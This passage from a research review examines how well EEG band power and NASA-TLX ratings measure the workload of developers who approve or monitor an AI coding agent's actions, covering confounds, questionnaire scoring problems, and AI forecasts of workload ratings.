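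The location of a theta increase doesn't show whether fatigue or workload caused it, since Tran and colleagues found increases above 1 with fatigue at the front, centre and back of the head. Alpha is more helpful because it usually falls with workload and rises with fatigue, so a rise in both theta and alpha suggests fatigue. This pattern is unreliable, though, because both bands also rose with task demand in Puma and colleagues' study.

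*The Theta Paradox* (Snipes, Krugliakova and colleagues, 2022) varied load and sleepiness in the same 18 young adults. The participants memorised one, three or six symbols and held them in mind for four seconds. They did this when rested, after four hours' sleep, and after about twenty hours awake. When they were rested, three symbols produced more theta at Fz than one (g = 0.76). Sleep deprivation had a larger effect, up to g = 1.57 at the most affected electrode, even with only one symbol to remember. It raised theta so much in the easy trials that the difference between easy and hard trials was no longer significant. Most participants did the sessions in the same order, so practice may have contributed. But if the result holds, a sleepy overseer could have high theta whatever she is doing, with no further rise when the prompts get harder.

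Theta from drowsiness may be slower than theta from concentration. *Assessing the effects of an 8-week mindfulness training program on neural oscillations* found theta at about 4 cycles per second and further back on the head during lapses of attention, and at about 6 near the front midline during focused attention. The analysis was exploratory and studied meditation, so it is a reason to look at theta's exact frequency, but that frequency can't yet be used as a test for sleepiness.

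Alpha changes over the course of an experiment even in people who have slept well. In *Characterising time-on-task effects on oscillatory and aperiodic EEG components*, alpha power rose over five blocks of a visual task and the frequency of the alpha peak fell. *Spontaneous Oscillatory Activity in Episodic Timing* compared rest recordings from before and after an experiment and found that the alpha peak had grown from 18.7 to 21.6, about 15%, though its frequency hadn't changed significantly. The reason for the rise isn't certain. People may process less of what they see or have to work harder to ignore distractions.

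The shift in frequency can by itself change the measured theta/alpha ratio. Suppose someone's alpha rhythm peaks at 8.3 cycles per second when she is fresh and at 7.7 an hour later. An analyst who puts the boundary between the theta and alpha bands at 8 will then count much of her alpha as theta. Her theta/alpha ratio will go up although neither rhythm has become stronger or weaker.

The standard control is counterbalancing, in which half the participants do the easy condition first and half do the hard one first. Short sessions and ratings of sleepiness also help. Researchers should ask about sleep and coffee too, but they can't subtract a fixed amount for each cup, because the effect of caffeine on theta depends on how sleepy the person was to begin with, according to *The Caffeinated Brain Part 3*, a 2026 review.

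### Stress and emotion

A developer who knows that a wrong click could delete a database may be under stress even if the prompts are easy to judge. Evidence on how stress affects band power is contradictory. *Effects of acute psychosocial stress on source level EEG power* found no significant change in theta, alpha or beta at frontal electrodes. Its Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by a factor of 6.4 for theta and 8.8 for beta, but only 1.24 for alpha, which is inconclusive. A meta-analysis that *DeepAttNet* summarises found a consistent fall in alpha and no significant change in beta.

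In *Multimodal assessment of acute stress dynamics using an aversive video paradigm (AVP)*, distressing film clips lowered EEG power between 4 and 15 Hz, including frontal theta. *Increase in Beta Power Reflects Attentional Top-Down Modulation After Psychosocial Stress Induction* linked stress and anxiety to changes in beta power during an attention task. These studies used very different methods, and any two film clips also differ in content.

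The most consistent EEG finding for stress is a fall in alpha power, which is also the usual sign of workload. A workload score based on alpha could therefore rise because an overseer is worried rather than busy. Frontal theta looks safer, since stress seems to lower it or leave it unchanged. To help separate stress from workload, researchers can keep the stakes the same across conditions and ask participants how stressed they felt. Heart rate and skin conductance are of limited use as a check on stress because they also respond to mental effort.

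### The screen and the eyes

Alpha power over the back of the head falls when people process more visual information. If the harder version of a task has more on the screen, alpha may fall for that reason alone. Hogervorst, Brouwer and van Erp (2014), in *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures*, say that many workload studies have this flaw, or a similar one with body movement. They avoided both by using an n-back task in which only the amount to remember changed between levels, while the letters on the screen and the number of key presses stayed the same.

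With these controls, alpha still differed strongly between load levels in a group analysis, but theta did not differ significantly. This counts somewhat against the view that frontal theta is the best index, although a single non-significant result can't overturn a pooled estimate. Using one electrode, Pz, models fitted to each person distinguished low from high load in two-minute stretches 86% of the time. So band power can reflect load even when differences in the picture and hand movements don't explain the result. Time also strongly affected most of the experiment's measures.

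People may look at the same screen in different ways. The eyeball has a voltage between its front and back, so the voltage at nearby electrodes changes whenever the eye turns. *Combining EEG and eye tracking*, a study of how to correct for this, found that each saccade (a quick jump of the eyes from one point to another) raised power below 10 cycles per second, most of all at frontal electrodes. That range contains the whole theta band and part of alpha. A developer who reads sixty prompts makes far more saccades than one who watches a progress bar, so her apparent frontal theta could rise just from reading. But people also tend to blink less when they have a lot to look at, and fewer blinks would lower apparent theta.

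In the study, independent component analysis, the cleaning method used for blinks, completely removed this low-frequency rise. Analysts without an eye tracker may do less well because they can't as easily check which components follow eye movements. No cleaning method should remove the brain's own response to each new thing the eyes land on, and more reading produces more of these responses, whether or not the reading is difficult.

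### Muscles and hands

Muscles in the head and neck affect beta most. Their activity starts at around 15 cycles per second. *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* cites a study that found frequencies of 20–30 cycles per second for the frontal muscles, which is within the beta band. Between 20 and 100 cycles per second, muscle signals can be 10 to 200 times larger than the brain's, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 expert review. Someone who frowns at a confusing prompt can therefore show a large rise in beta with no change in her brain's rhythms.

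The best evidence on how well cleaning works comes from *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*. It compared cleaned recordings of six healthy people in their normal state with recordings of the same people while fully paralysed, and therefore free of muscle activity. Above 25 cycles per second, muscle signals increasingly exceeded brain signals, more so with distance from the top of the head. One method, the Laplacian, emphasises local activity by comparing each electrode with its neighbours. It did well near the top of the head, even up to 100 cycles per second, but it requires closely spaced electrodes and doesn't make recordings from the forehead or temples usable.

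Part of the pooled beta effect of 0.50 may therefore come from facial muscle tension. A researcher can put extra sensors on the forehead and jaw to see whether muscle activity differs between conditions, or leave out beta. *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG* found that some muscles around the head stay active even when people think they are relaxed, so a rest recording is not a muscle-free baseline.

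Hand movement also changes the brain's own signals. When people prepare and make a movement, beta and mu power usually fall over the motor cortex, a strip that runs across the top of the head. The mu rhythm has nearly the same frequencies as alpha, so typing can produce what looks like the drop in alpha that researchers expect from workload. The simplest control is to require the same key presses in every condition. Leaving out the electrodes over the motor cortex also helps, but other electrodes still pick up some of the signal.

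### Driving and watching a replay

Li, Kambara and Koike (2025), in *Neural signatures of engagement in driving*, compared active control with passive monitoring using identical visuals. Eleven people drove a simulated racing car around the Monza circuit for 15 to 20 minutes. After a break of five to ten minutes, they watched a replay of their own drive with their hands on their knees. The researchers told them to monitor it as if overseeing an automated car, but they couldn't intervene. The researchers measured band power in the 0.7 seconds after each straight or curve began, and used a model of the head to estimate which brain areas the signals came from.

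Frontal theta was higher while driving than while watching the replay, on both straights and curves, and the difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. That fits the idea that driving takes more mental control than watching. But alpha at the back of the head was also higher while driving (p = 0.001 on straights and p < 0.001 on curves). Less alpha is usually taken to mean more workload, which would make watching the replay harder than driving.

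Li and colleagues suggest that alpha rose because drivers were filtering out visual information they didn't need. This is plausible, since other research connects alpha with suppressing irrelevant input, but the experiment didn't test it. The alpha result was exploratory, and they did not correct it for multiple tests. When discussing a classifier, they also describe alpha at the back of the head as suppressed during driving, which is the opposite of the main result.

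Driving also always came before the replay. Fatigue should raise theta and alpha in the second session, so it would have worked against both findings. Familiarity is harder to rule out, because everyone had already driven the laps they were watching. The sessions also differed in hand movement. During driving, mu power over the motor areas fell by about half on straights, and beta power there was higher on curves than in the replay.

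Comparing people who approve an AI's actions with people who watch it act is much like comparing driving with watching. If theta and alpha are both higher in the active condition, a theta/alpha ratio may miss the difference, and an alpha score may rank the conditions in the wrong order. Theta alone is also hard to interpret. It was higher on curves than on straights when people drove, but not when they watched. Perhaps theta was accurate because curves aren't harder for passengers, or perhaps it responds to difficulty only when people have to act. Researchers studying passive monitoring would need to know which is true.

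### The aperiodic background

All these confounds assume that band power measures a rhythm, and it partly doesn't. An EEG spectrum has peaks where there are rhythms, on top of a smooth background that slopes down from low to high frequencies. Researchers call this background aperiodic, because it doesn't repeat at any particular frequency. Its power roughly follows a simple formula:

- Background power = constant / frequency^exponent

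A larger exponent gives a steeper slope. Here are two backgrounds with no rhythm in them at all, with the constants chosen so that both have a power of 6 at 10 cycles per second:

| Frequency | Power, exponent 1 | Power, exponent 1.5 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (theta) | 10 | 12.9 | +29% |
| 10 (alpha) | 6 | 6 | none |
| 20 (beta) | 3 | 2.1 | −29% |

An analyst who looked only at these frequencies would report that theta rose and beta fell. The theta/alpha ratio would rise from 1.67 to 2.15, a standard sign of higher workload. A change in the constant alone would change every band by the same percentage, so the ratio would stay the same.

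Donoghue, Dominguez and Voytek (2020), in *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity*, tested how strongly band ratios track the aperiodic exponent, which describes the slope of the spectrum. They used recordings from 111 children and adults resting with their eyes closed. The theta/beta ratio correlated much more strongly with the exponent (0.77) than with the theta rhythm (0.34). The theta/alpha ratio correlated less with the exponent (0.26) and mostly reflected alpha (−0.89). Alpha is especially strong when the eyes are closed, so it may dominate the ratio less during a task. But these figures suggest that a theta/alpha "workload index" is often little more than an inverse measure of alpha, so anything that changes alpha can change the index.

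Software can fit the background and subtract it, leaving only the peaks. A researcher who wants to know whether a rhythm changed has to do this, but the background may be useful if she only wants to predict workload. In an experiment described in *Linking the multiple-demand cognitive control system to human electrophysiological activity*, people silently counted down from 100 in ones or from 300 in sevens, and features of the background tracked the difficulty better than the rhythms did. Frelih, Matkovič and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of aperiodic EEG activity provides sensitive index of cognitive state changes*, reach a similar conclusion for a working memory task.

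The direction of the effect differs between studies, however. *Cognitive load-dependent effects of HD-tDCS on the executive vigilance decrement* cites studies in which the slope became flatter when people went from rest to a task, and one in which it became steeper during a video game. Muscle activity also flattens the slope, so the fitted background may reflect frowning as well as a change in the brain.

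### Schroeder's four datasets

Schroeder's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces*, analysed the same recordings with and without the background. It covers 80 people in four experiments, using headsets with seven to 64 electrodes. Everyone did an n-back task and a multitasking simulation, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained on an earlier day to reduce learning effects. In the main session of about two and a half hours, they did every level three times in shuffled order.

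Schroeder took unusual care over confounds. There was no rest condition, because rest differs from work in muscle activity. The simulation always showed the same four subtasks, so that people wouldn't have new places to look when it got harder. The joystick and radio subtasks also stayed much the same, to keep arm movement and noise similar. The results nevertheless depended heavily on the background:

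| Task and band | As difficulty rose, background included | As difficulty rose, background removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multitasking, theta | Rose across the head | Rose mainly in small areas, often frontal |
| Multitasking, alpha | Rose in some places and fell in others | Fell |
| Multitasking, beta | Rose | Fell |
| n-back, theta | Inconsistent, often falling at the back | Inconsistent |
| n-back, alpha | Fell | Fell |
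| n-back, beta | Fell slightly | Fell only between the easiest and hardest levels |

Removing the background reversed the beta result, so two researchers could have reported opposite effects from the same multitasking data if one had removed it and the other had used ordinary band power. Schroeder suggests that this could explain some of the conflicting findings on workload, which is reasonable for alpha and beta, whose results vary most between studies.

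The slope did not change significantly with difficulty in the n-back. In the multitasking simulation, it tended to become steeper at the front of the head and flatter at the back as difficulty increased, though not in every experiment. Schroeder considers changes in visual cortex activity a possible explanation for the flattening at the back. Muscle activity and hand movements may also have affected the EEG. The harder simulation required many more responses because more scales and pumps failed, and beta rose with difficulty in that task but not in the n-back, where the letters came at the same pace at every difficulty level.

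To measure the effect of time on task, Schroeder compared the first and last of the three rounds. Alpha rose in both tasks, particularly between 8 and 10 cycles per second and most widely in the n-back. The rise remained after the background was removed, and the slope showed no significant change over time. Theta also rose in the n-back, but not in every dataset or with both methods. Time on task therefore seems to change the alpha rhythm itself, as in the five-block study above. In contrast, much of the effect of difficulty in the simulation came from the background.

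Even with this much control, small differences in workload were hard to detect. Classifiers separated the extreme levels of a task with 80–90% accuracy, but neighbouring levels, such as the 0-back and 1-back, with only about 60%. The type of headset made little difference.

### Approving each output compared with monitoring

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether approving every command takes more mental capacity than monitoring. The developer spends half an hour answering prompts, and another half-hour watching the agent work with a stop button in reach. Her band power will differ between the two for many reasons:

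| What differs | Likely effect apart from workload | Control | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One session comes second | More alpha, perhaps more theta, in the later session | Counterbalancing | Unequal after-effects |
| Monitoring is dull | More theta and alpha while monitoring | Short sessions, sleepiness ratings | Most of it |
| Sleep and caffeine, if the sessions are on different days | Theta higher or lower | Both sessions on one day | More fatigue in the later session |
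| Worry about a wrong click | Probably less alpha while approving | Equal stakes, stress ratings | Some of it |
| Text and prompts on the screen | Less alpha at the back while approving | Matched displays | Differences in where people look |
| Prompts that appear suddenly | Brief bursts of theta while approving | Matched displays | A prompt matters more to someone who must answer it |
| Eye movements from reading | More frontal theta while approving | Recorded eye signals, component analysis | The brain's response to each new word |
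| Frowning and tense muscles | More beta while approving | Recorded muscle signals, or leaving out beta | Contamination away from the top of the head |
| Key presses | Less alpha and beta over the motor cortex while approving | The same presses in both sessions | Monitoring becomes more active |
| Slope of the background | Any band, in either direction | Results with and without the background | Doubt about what the slope reflects |

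Matching the displays across conditions removes the most confounds at once. The researcher can record one person's approval session and have someone else monitor the recording, so both see the same prompts at the same times. Another person's session works better than the participant's own, which the driving study used, because the material is new to the participant and either condition can come first.

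Counterbalancing works if both sessions have the same after-effect. If the first half-hour session adds 1 unit of alpha to the second, people who approve second and people who monitor second both have 1 unit too much in that session, and the two errors cancel. But if monitoring makes people drowsier and adds 2 units, while approving still adds 1, the average comparison is off by (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 units. A long break between the sessions reduces this error, but it can't remove drowsiness that develops *during* monitoring, which is a consequence of the job and arguably part of what an employer wants to know.

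A single rest baseline used for both sessions cancels out when the sessions are compared. Recording a separate baseline before each session can correct for slow drift between them. For example, suppose theta power is 4.0 at rest and 5.0 while approving, then 4.6 at rest and 5.2 while monitoring. Theta power is higher during monitoring, but it rises less from rest (0.6 against 1.0). Separate baselines do not correct for drift within a session.

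Even after these steps, comparing the two jobs would still mix workload with the difference between acting and watching, which changed both theta and alpha in the driving study. The researcher would learn more by also varying difficulty within each job, using easier and harder commands at the same pace. What participants see and how they move their hands would then differ much less between the readings she compares. If theta rises with difficulty during approval but not during monitoring, she can't use it to rank the two jobs by workload.

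## What does NASA-TLX measure, and where does it go wrong?

NASA-TLX avoids most of the confounds of EEG, since frowning or moving her eyes doesn't change how the developer fills in a form. It also costs almost nothing, which partly explains its popularity. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 522 papers that used it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. In 2024, nearly one in ten CHI papers used it. Scores usually rise when the same person does a harder version of a task. Researchers disagree about what else the scores measure, and some of the problems with NASA-TLX are worse for overseeing AI than for flying an aircraft.

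### What Hart and Staveland wanted

Hart and Staveland wanted a rating that would respond to differences in workload within and between tasks, show where the load came from, and vary little between people doing the same task. The last was difficult because people mean different things by "workload". One person rates how difficult the task was, while another rates how hard she tried. Hart and Staveland therefore collected ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation, and used them to choose the six scales. NASA's manual reports that the combined scores varied substantially less between raters than single ratings of workload did.

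Hart and Staveland chose the scales partly for how well they predicted people's ratings of their overall workload, so the questionnaire captures what people mean by "workload". It can't show that people's ratings are accurate, and Hart and Staveland acknowledge that there is no objective "actual" workload to check them against. Experts who reviewed the questionnaire for a George Mason University database of scales noted that NASA had reported a test of validity, but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six ratings reflect one underlying quantity.

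### Does the score rise with demand?

Kuo and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of this. They recruited 162 people online, 54 for each of three tasks: writing an email from an attachment, buying items on a mock shopping website, and solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Everyone did an ordinary version of their task, a more complex one and a badly presented one, in varying order. The badly presented website, for example, replaced "small" and "large" with numbers that a separate guide explained. The average raw TLX scores, converted here to the usual range of 0 to 100, were:

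| Task | Ordinary | More complex | Badly presented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | 48.0 | 52.9 | 51.4 |
| Website | 20.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Chatbot | 46.1 | 57.5 | 52.4 |

All six increases over the ordinary version were statistically significant and ranged from 3 to 13 points. People differed by much more than that, since the reported standard errors imply a standard deviation of 15 to 23 points among people doing the same ordinary task. Fifty-four people were enough to detect the 5-point difference between the ordinary and complex emails because everyone wrote both. With a separate group for each email, a study would have needed about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

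This helps explain why NASA-TLX failed to distinguish the slow and fast versions of a typing task in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 98 people typed with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn. Some participants had one second to react to each step, and the others had half a second. The average raw TLX score was 52 for the slow version and 48 for the fast one, the opposite of the expected direction, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Babaei and colleagues consider this lack of sensitivity worrying because their sample was far larger than those of most CHI studies.

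The result is weaker evidence than it looks because each participant tried only one version and, as Babaei and colleagues point out, had nothing to compare it with. The fast version may also not have been much harder. It took 11.8 steps per character instead of 5.6, but each step was half as long, so both groups spent just under six seconds on a character.

Ratings track workload better in simulators closer to oversight. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, summarise four studies in settings such as nuclear control rooms and unmanned vehicle operation. Every manipulation intended to raise workload raised the ratings. Matthews and colleagues add that ratings respond more to the number of tasks a person has than to how demanding the responses are. An overseer given a second system to watch may therefore report a larger increase in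 workload than one whose decisions become harder.

### Memory and personal standards

The developer fills in the form after her hour of prompts, when she can directly recall only the last few minutes. Hart and Staveland accepted that she has to reconstruct the rest. Matthews and colleagues think that brief peaks in workload and unexpected workload can disproportionately influence this reconstruction. They also suspect that ratings are more valid for people with a good memory for events, and for tasks in which little happens.

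One remedy is to ask more often. Babaei and colleagues mention the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, which repeats a single question throughout the task. This shows how workload changes over the hour, but it interrupts the task. Remembered workload may also be useful in itself. A developer who feels overloaded may drop parts of the job, even when the demands are low, according to Hart and Staveland. Her impression of the hour may therefore predict what she does next better than an accurate record would.

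Differences in how people use the scale are harder to deal with. Babaei and colleagues cite a survey of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, and another survey in which they ranged from about 6 to 88. In two of the second survey's samples, people only waited, yet they scored 12.0 and 14.8. We therefore learn little from the developer's score of 42 until she has rated something else. Matthews and colleagues suggest correcting ratings for a personal baseline, such as her rating of a trivial task, as is done with heart rate, but researchers rarely do this.

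Hart also warned that a very different experience just beforehand can influence a rating. Babaei and colleagues tested this by giving everyone an easy memory task before one round of typing and a hard one before the other. The NASA-TLX scores for typing were 49.9 and 50.6, so the difficulty of the memory task apparently had no effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants were told to ignore the memory task, and the questionnaire had also failed to distinguish between the two typing speeds.

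Scores also depend on the form itself. In one experiment that Babaei and colleagues cite, people reported higher workload when they filled in the form on a computer than on paper. *Design Matters* (2025) reports that the visual design of the scales and the rounding of people's marks both affect the results, and Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* examines the reversed direction of the Performance line. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using one format throughout a study, but comparisons with published scores remain doubtful.

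### Six ratings in one number

Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because people have different ideas of workload. According to an analysis by Nygren that Babaei and colleagues cite, averaging several ratings reduced the variation between people, and the weights contributed nothing to that reduction. The weights are also rather arbitrary, because anyone who makes the fifteen choices consistently ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The scale they consider most important counts for a third of the score and the least important for nothing, even if they see little difference between the two. The weights do record what people think caused the load, but Babaei and colleagues recommend raw TLX for computing a score.

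Averaging without weights has its own difficulty. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, which concerns patient monitoring, divides the scales into three about the demands of the task and three about how the person deals with it. Very different working hours can then produce the same number. Here are the developer's ratings from her hour of prompts beside those of an imaginary colleague who spent the hour watching an agent that never went wrong:

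| Scale | Rushed approver | Bored monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 70 | 55 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 80 | 15 |
| Performance | 30 | 65 |
| Effort | 60 | 75 |
| Frustration | 50 | 85 |
| Raw TLX | 50 | 50 |

Hart and Staveland knew that equal scores could come from different kinds of load, and offered the separate ratings as the solution. The six ratings do distinguish these two people. But they often rise and fall together, which Hart took as a sign that they all measure some aspect of the same thing.

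Hernandez, Roll and colleagues (2022) tested that idea on whole days in *Validation of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*. Fifty-one adults with type 1 diabetes rated their day's workload every evening for two weeks. Factor analysis tests whether a single underlying quantity could explain why ratings vary together. Here, one factor fitted the six items poorly. The items' internal consistency from day to day was 0.515, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually want. (Babaei and colleagues found 0.74 in their typing task, where most of the variation was between people.) A single factor did fit four of the items: mental demand, temporal demand, effort and frustration. Hernandez and colleagues call this "mental strain". They found the four-item set by exploring the same data, and frustration was only weakly related to the common factor, so the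 set needs testing on other people.

They still defend the six-item score, arguing that low consistency is not a defect. Physical demand and frustration may both add to workload without rising together, just as rent and heating both add to household costs without rising in the same month. The six-item score was higher on workdays than on days off, and it had slightly stronger links with fatigue and pain than the four-item score. Neither score was related to performance on tests of attention and visual search, on the same day or the next, which suggests that an overseer's workload ratings may not predict her alertness well.

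Other researchers would rather change the items. *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)* (2022) replaces the frustration item with emotional demand, and the performance item with the demand of monitoring one's own performance. An overseer could rate that monitoring demand without knowing how many errors she had missed.

### Can anyone average the ratings?

There is a more basic objection. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, criticise the score on grounds of measurement theory. In that field a conclusion is "meaningless" if someone could reverse it by re-expressing the same ratings in an equally legitimate way. Suppose the ratings only establish an order, so that 90 is more than 50 and 50 is more than 20, but nobody knows by how much. Any stretching of the scale that keeps the order is then legitimate.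 With only two scales, to keep the arithmetic short:

| Interface | Mental demand | Frustration | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, as rated | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B, as rated | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| A, stretched | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B, stretched | 10 | 70 | 40 |

B has the higher workload before the stretching and the lower one after it, although every rating has kept its rank.

There is some evidence that the steps on the scale are unequal. Babaei and colleagues cite Estes, who found that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a step in the middle of the scale corresponds to a different amount of workload from a step near either end. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

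If the developer rates one interface higher than another on all six scales, stretching the scales cannot reverse the order of her averages. In Kuo and colleagues' website task, the badly presented version averaged higher than the complex one on every scale, so that ranking would probably hold. The order can reverse when some ratings rise and others fall. That is quite likely in oversight, because someone who goes from a rushed shift to a dull one may report less time pressure and more frustration.

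Babaei and colleagues recommend either statistical tests that use only the rank of the scores or a model that treats each rating as an ordered category. Modelling the six ratings separately avoids the problem Bolton and colleagues describe, but rank tests on raw TLX don't, because the analyst has already averaged the ratings before ranking the scores.

### What Matthews, De Winter and Hancock conclude

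Matthews and colleagues note that different measures of workload often disagree with one another and with performance. They think better instruments would reduce this disagreement but not remove it, and conclude that the measures capture several distinct things. They consider two ways forward.

The operational approach treats a TLX score as what people marked on the form and what the researcher did with the marks, not as a measure of some quantity in the person's head. The score is valuable insofar as it predicts things that matter, such as errors. De Winter had argued for this approach in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*. Matthews and colleagues think it will often be enough for practitioners.

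Researchers who take the representational approach keep looking for something real that the ratings measure. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect self-regulation, meaning how people judge their state against their goals and adjust what they do. Across three studies, people who reported more workload also felt more threatened by the task and less in control of it, but they found it more challenging too. If this interpretation is right, the developer's score measures how well she thinks she is coping, which is worth knowing but isn't the same as how much of her capacity the prompts use.

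Under the operational approach, much of the dispute about numbers and constructs no longer matters, but the ratings have to predict an outcome, which for oversight should be missed errors. Matthews and colleagues list correlations between TLX ratings and actual performance in several demanding tasks, some of which resemble monitoring. In the table below, a negative correlation means that people who did worse tended to give higher ratings.

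| Task | People | Overall score | Performance rating | Effort rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching for rare signals, 12 minutes | 342 | −0.01 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| Watching for rare signals, 36 minutes | 187 | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.24 |
| Surveillance with an unmanned ground vehicle: noticing changes | 150 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| The same mission: spotting threats | 150 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

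The overall score is close to useless for identifying people who miss things, except perhaps in the change-detection task. One reason, shown in the first two rows, is that people who tried harder did better, while people who thought they had done badly usually had. Both ratings raise the total, so their opposite relationships with misses partly cancel out. A researcher who wants to predict misses would do better to look at the two ratings separately. However, these are comparisons between people, and a rise in one person's score from her usual level might be more informative.

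### How researchers use it, and what Babaei and colleagues advise

Some problems with NASA-TLX come from careless use. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 CHI papers that measured workload and found 22 terms for what NASA-TLX measures, including "difficulty" and "cognitive load". Only 16 papers stated whether the score was raw or weighted. Researchers changed the number of points on the scales in 14 papers and used only the mental demand rating in two, perhaps because its name sounds like mental workload.

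They recommend that researchers define workload first and ask whether the study needs to measure it. They advise against using NASA-TLX as the default in human-computer interaction, partly because its ratings don't help designers much. A high frustration rating, for example, doesn't show a designer what to change. They suggest considering other questionnaires or a combination, though the alternative they tested, a 17-item questionnaire about specific mental resources, also failed to separate the two typing speeds. Researchers who use NASA-TLX should report the version, the format, any changes and whether they weighted the ratings, and should decide beforehand whether to analyse the total or the separate scales.

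### What goes wrong in oversight

A developer who trusts her coding agent and skims its commands can truthfully report a low workload. The effort question refers to how hard she worked to reach *her* level of performance, so she needs little effort if her standard is low. The mental demand question is about how much mental activity "was required", and she may take that to mean either what a proper check requires or what her own way of working took. A colleague who reads every line could interpret it the other way. Their scores would then differ both because they worked differently and because they interpreted the question differently, and nobody could separate the two effects afterwards.

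The Performance line is a problem because overseers mostly don't know what they missed. In the two signal-watching tasks, people had some idea of how well they had done, but in the vehicle mission, those who spotted fewer threats rated themselves hardly any worse. Feedback can also change the score even when the work stays the same. Suppose the developer rates her performance at 30, then learns that she approved three destructive commands and changes it to 90. Her raw TLX goes up by 60 / 6 = 10 points, a bigger difference than four of the six that Kuo and colleagues produced by making tasks harder. If only one group in an experiment gets feedback on seeded errors, the resulting change in scores could easily be mistaken for an effect on workload.

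Then there is the hour in which almost nothing happens. Say that a monitor's workload would merit a rating of 15 for 55 minutes and 90 for a five-minute emergency:

- Average over the hour = (55 × 15 + 5 × 90) / 60 ≈ 21

An accurate average would make this job look restful. If she mainly remembers the emergency, she may give a rating much nearer 90, which would make the job look exhausting. The researcher can't tell which of these her rating is closer to, and neither would show that the hour included both a quiet period and an emergency. It would help to have her rate the two separately, as long as she rates the emergency soon after it ends.

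### Forecasts by AI agents

Kuo and colleagues tested whether AI agents could predict the ratings before any person tried a task. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same three tasks in four ways. The model took the role of either a human or an AI estimating human workload, and it either read the materials or did the tasks, which meant writing the emails, clicking through the website and questioning the chatbot. Its ratings came closest to people's when it played a human and did the tasks. The correlation was highest in the chatbot task, at 0.83.

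That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Each correlation covers 54 pairs of averages, which include all six scales, so an agent that knew only that desk work is mentally but not physically demanding would already achieve some correlation. Some of the forecast levels were also far off. For the ordinary email, the agent forecast a raw TLX of 9.5, compared with 48.0 from people. Kuo and colleagues show that calibration against human ratings reduces such errors, but people must still supply those ratings.

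The agent rated the complex and badly presented versions as harder than the ordinary ones, but it was much less reliable at comparing the two with each other. People found the badly presented website harder than the complex one (33.5 against 26.4), while the agent ranked them the other way round (25.1 against 30.8). One reason may be that it overlooked the nuisance of product names that appeared only on hover. The agent also reversed the order for the emails, where the human difference was only marginal, and two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, made the same reversal.

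Kuo and colleagues conclude that forecasts can help designers improve a prototype before testing it with participants, but can't replace studies with people. A team redesigning a permission prompt could reasonably use an agent to check whether a new version takes more work than the old one, but not to choose between two new versions. None of the three tasks involved overseeing an AI's actions, and participants spent at most about half an hour on all three versions combined, so there is no evidence that an agent can forecast the workload of someone who has been approving commands all afternoon. A forecast also can't show whether a particular developer has stopped reading the prompts.

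## Do EEG and NASA-TLX agree, and what follows if they do not?

A researcher could record the developer's EEG during her hour of prompts and give her the questionnaire afterwards. If both measure workload, people with high theta should tend to have high scores, and the developer's theta and score should rise and fall together from one session to the next. Studies that compare people have mostly found little relation between theta and scores. There is less evidence about changes within one person, though it may show a stronger relation.

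### 150 people and five kinds of sensor

In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015), 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. They monitored a video feed for threatening people, a map for changes to its icons, or both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, heart activity and eye movements, measured blood flow to the brain with ultrasound and oxygen in the frontal cortex with infrared light, and asked participants to rate their workload.

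Several of these measures responded to demand, but not all to the same demands. NASA-TLX scores were higher for the map than for the video, and higher for two tasks than for one. An EEG index and how long people's eyes rested on each point also differed between one task and two. Frontal theta was higher for the map than for the video, but did not rise when people had to watch both.

Each measure was reliable, but the measures hardly correlated with one another. Correlations between NASA-TLX and the physiological measures were barely stronger than chance. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, looked for a common factor behind the readings of the same 150 people. They found several factors, each tied to a single type of sensor, but no general workload factor. The 2015 analysis also looked at how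 much each person's readings changed between low and high workload. It found a possible "effort" factor defined by heart rate variability and frontal oxygen, not by EEG or ratings.

Two measures can both respond to demand and yet be uncorrelated. Suppose a second task raises everyone's theta by 5% to 15% and their TLX scores by 5 to 15 points. Both averages go up, but the two increases can have a correlation of zero if the people whose theta rises most aren't the ones whose scores rise most. A team comparing two interfaces could then use either measure, but a supervisor who wants to know which of her developers is overloaded would get different names from each. Matthews and colleagues advise particular caution about individual operators.

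Group averages of EEG and NASA-TLX can disagree too. Matthews and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that in four simulation studies, ratings always rose with demand, but the physiological response differed in each. In a simulated nuclear control room, for example, people rated detecting changes in gauges as the hardest of three tasks, but it produced the most alpha and the least beta, which would normally suggest that it was the easiest.

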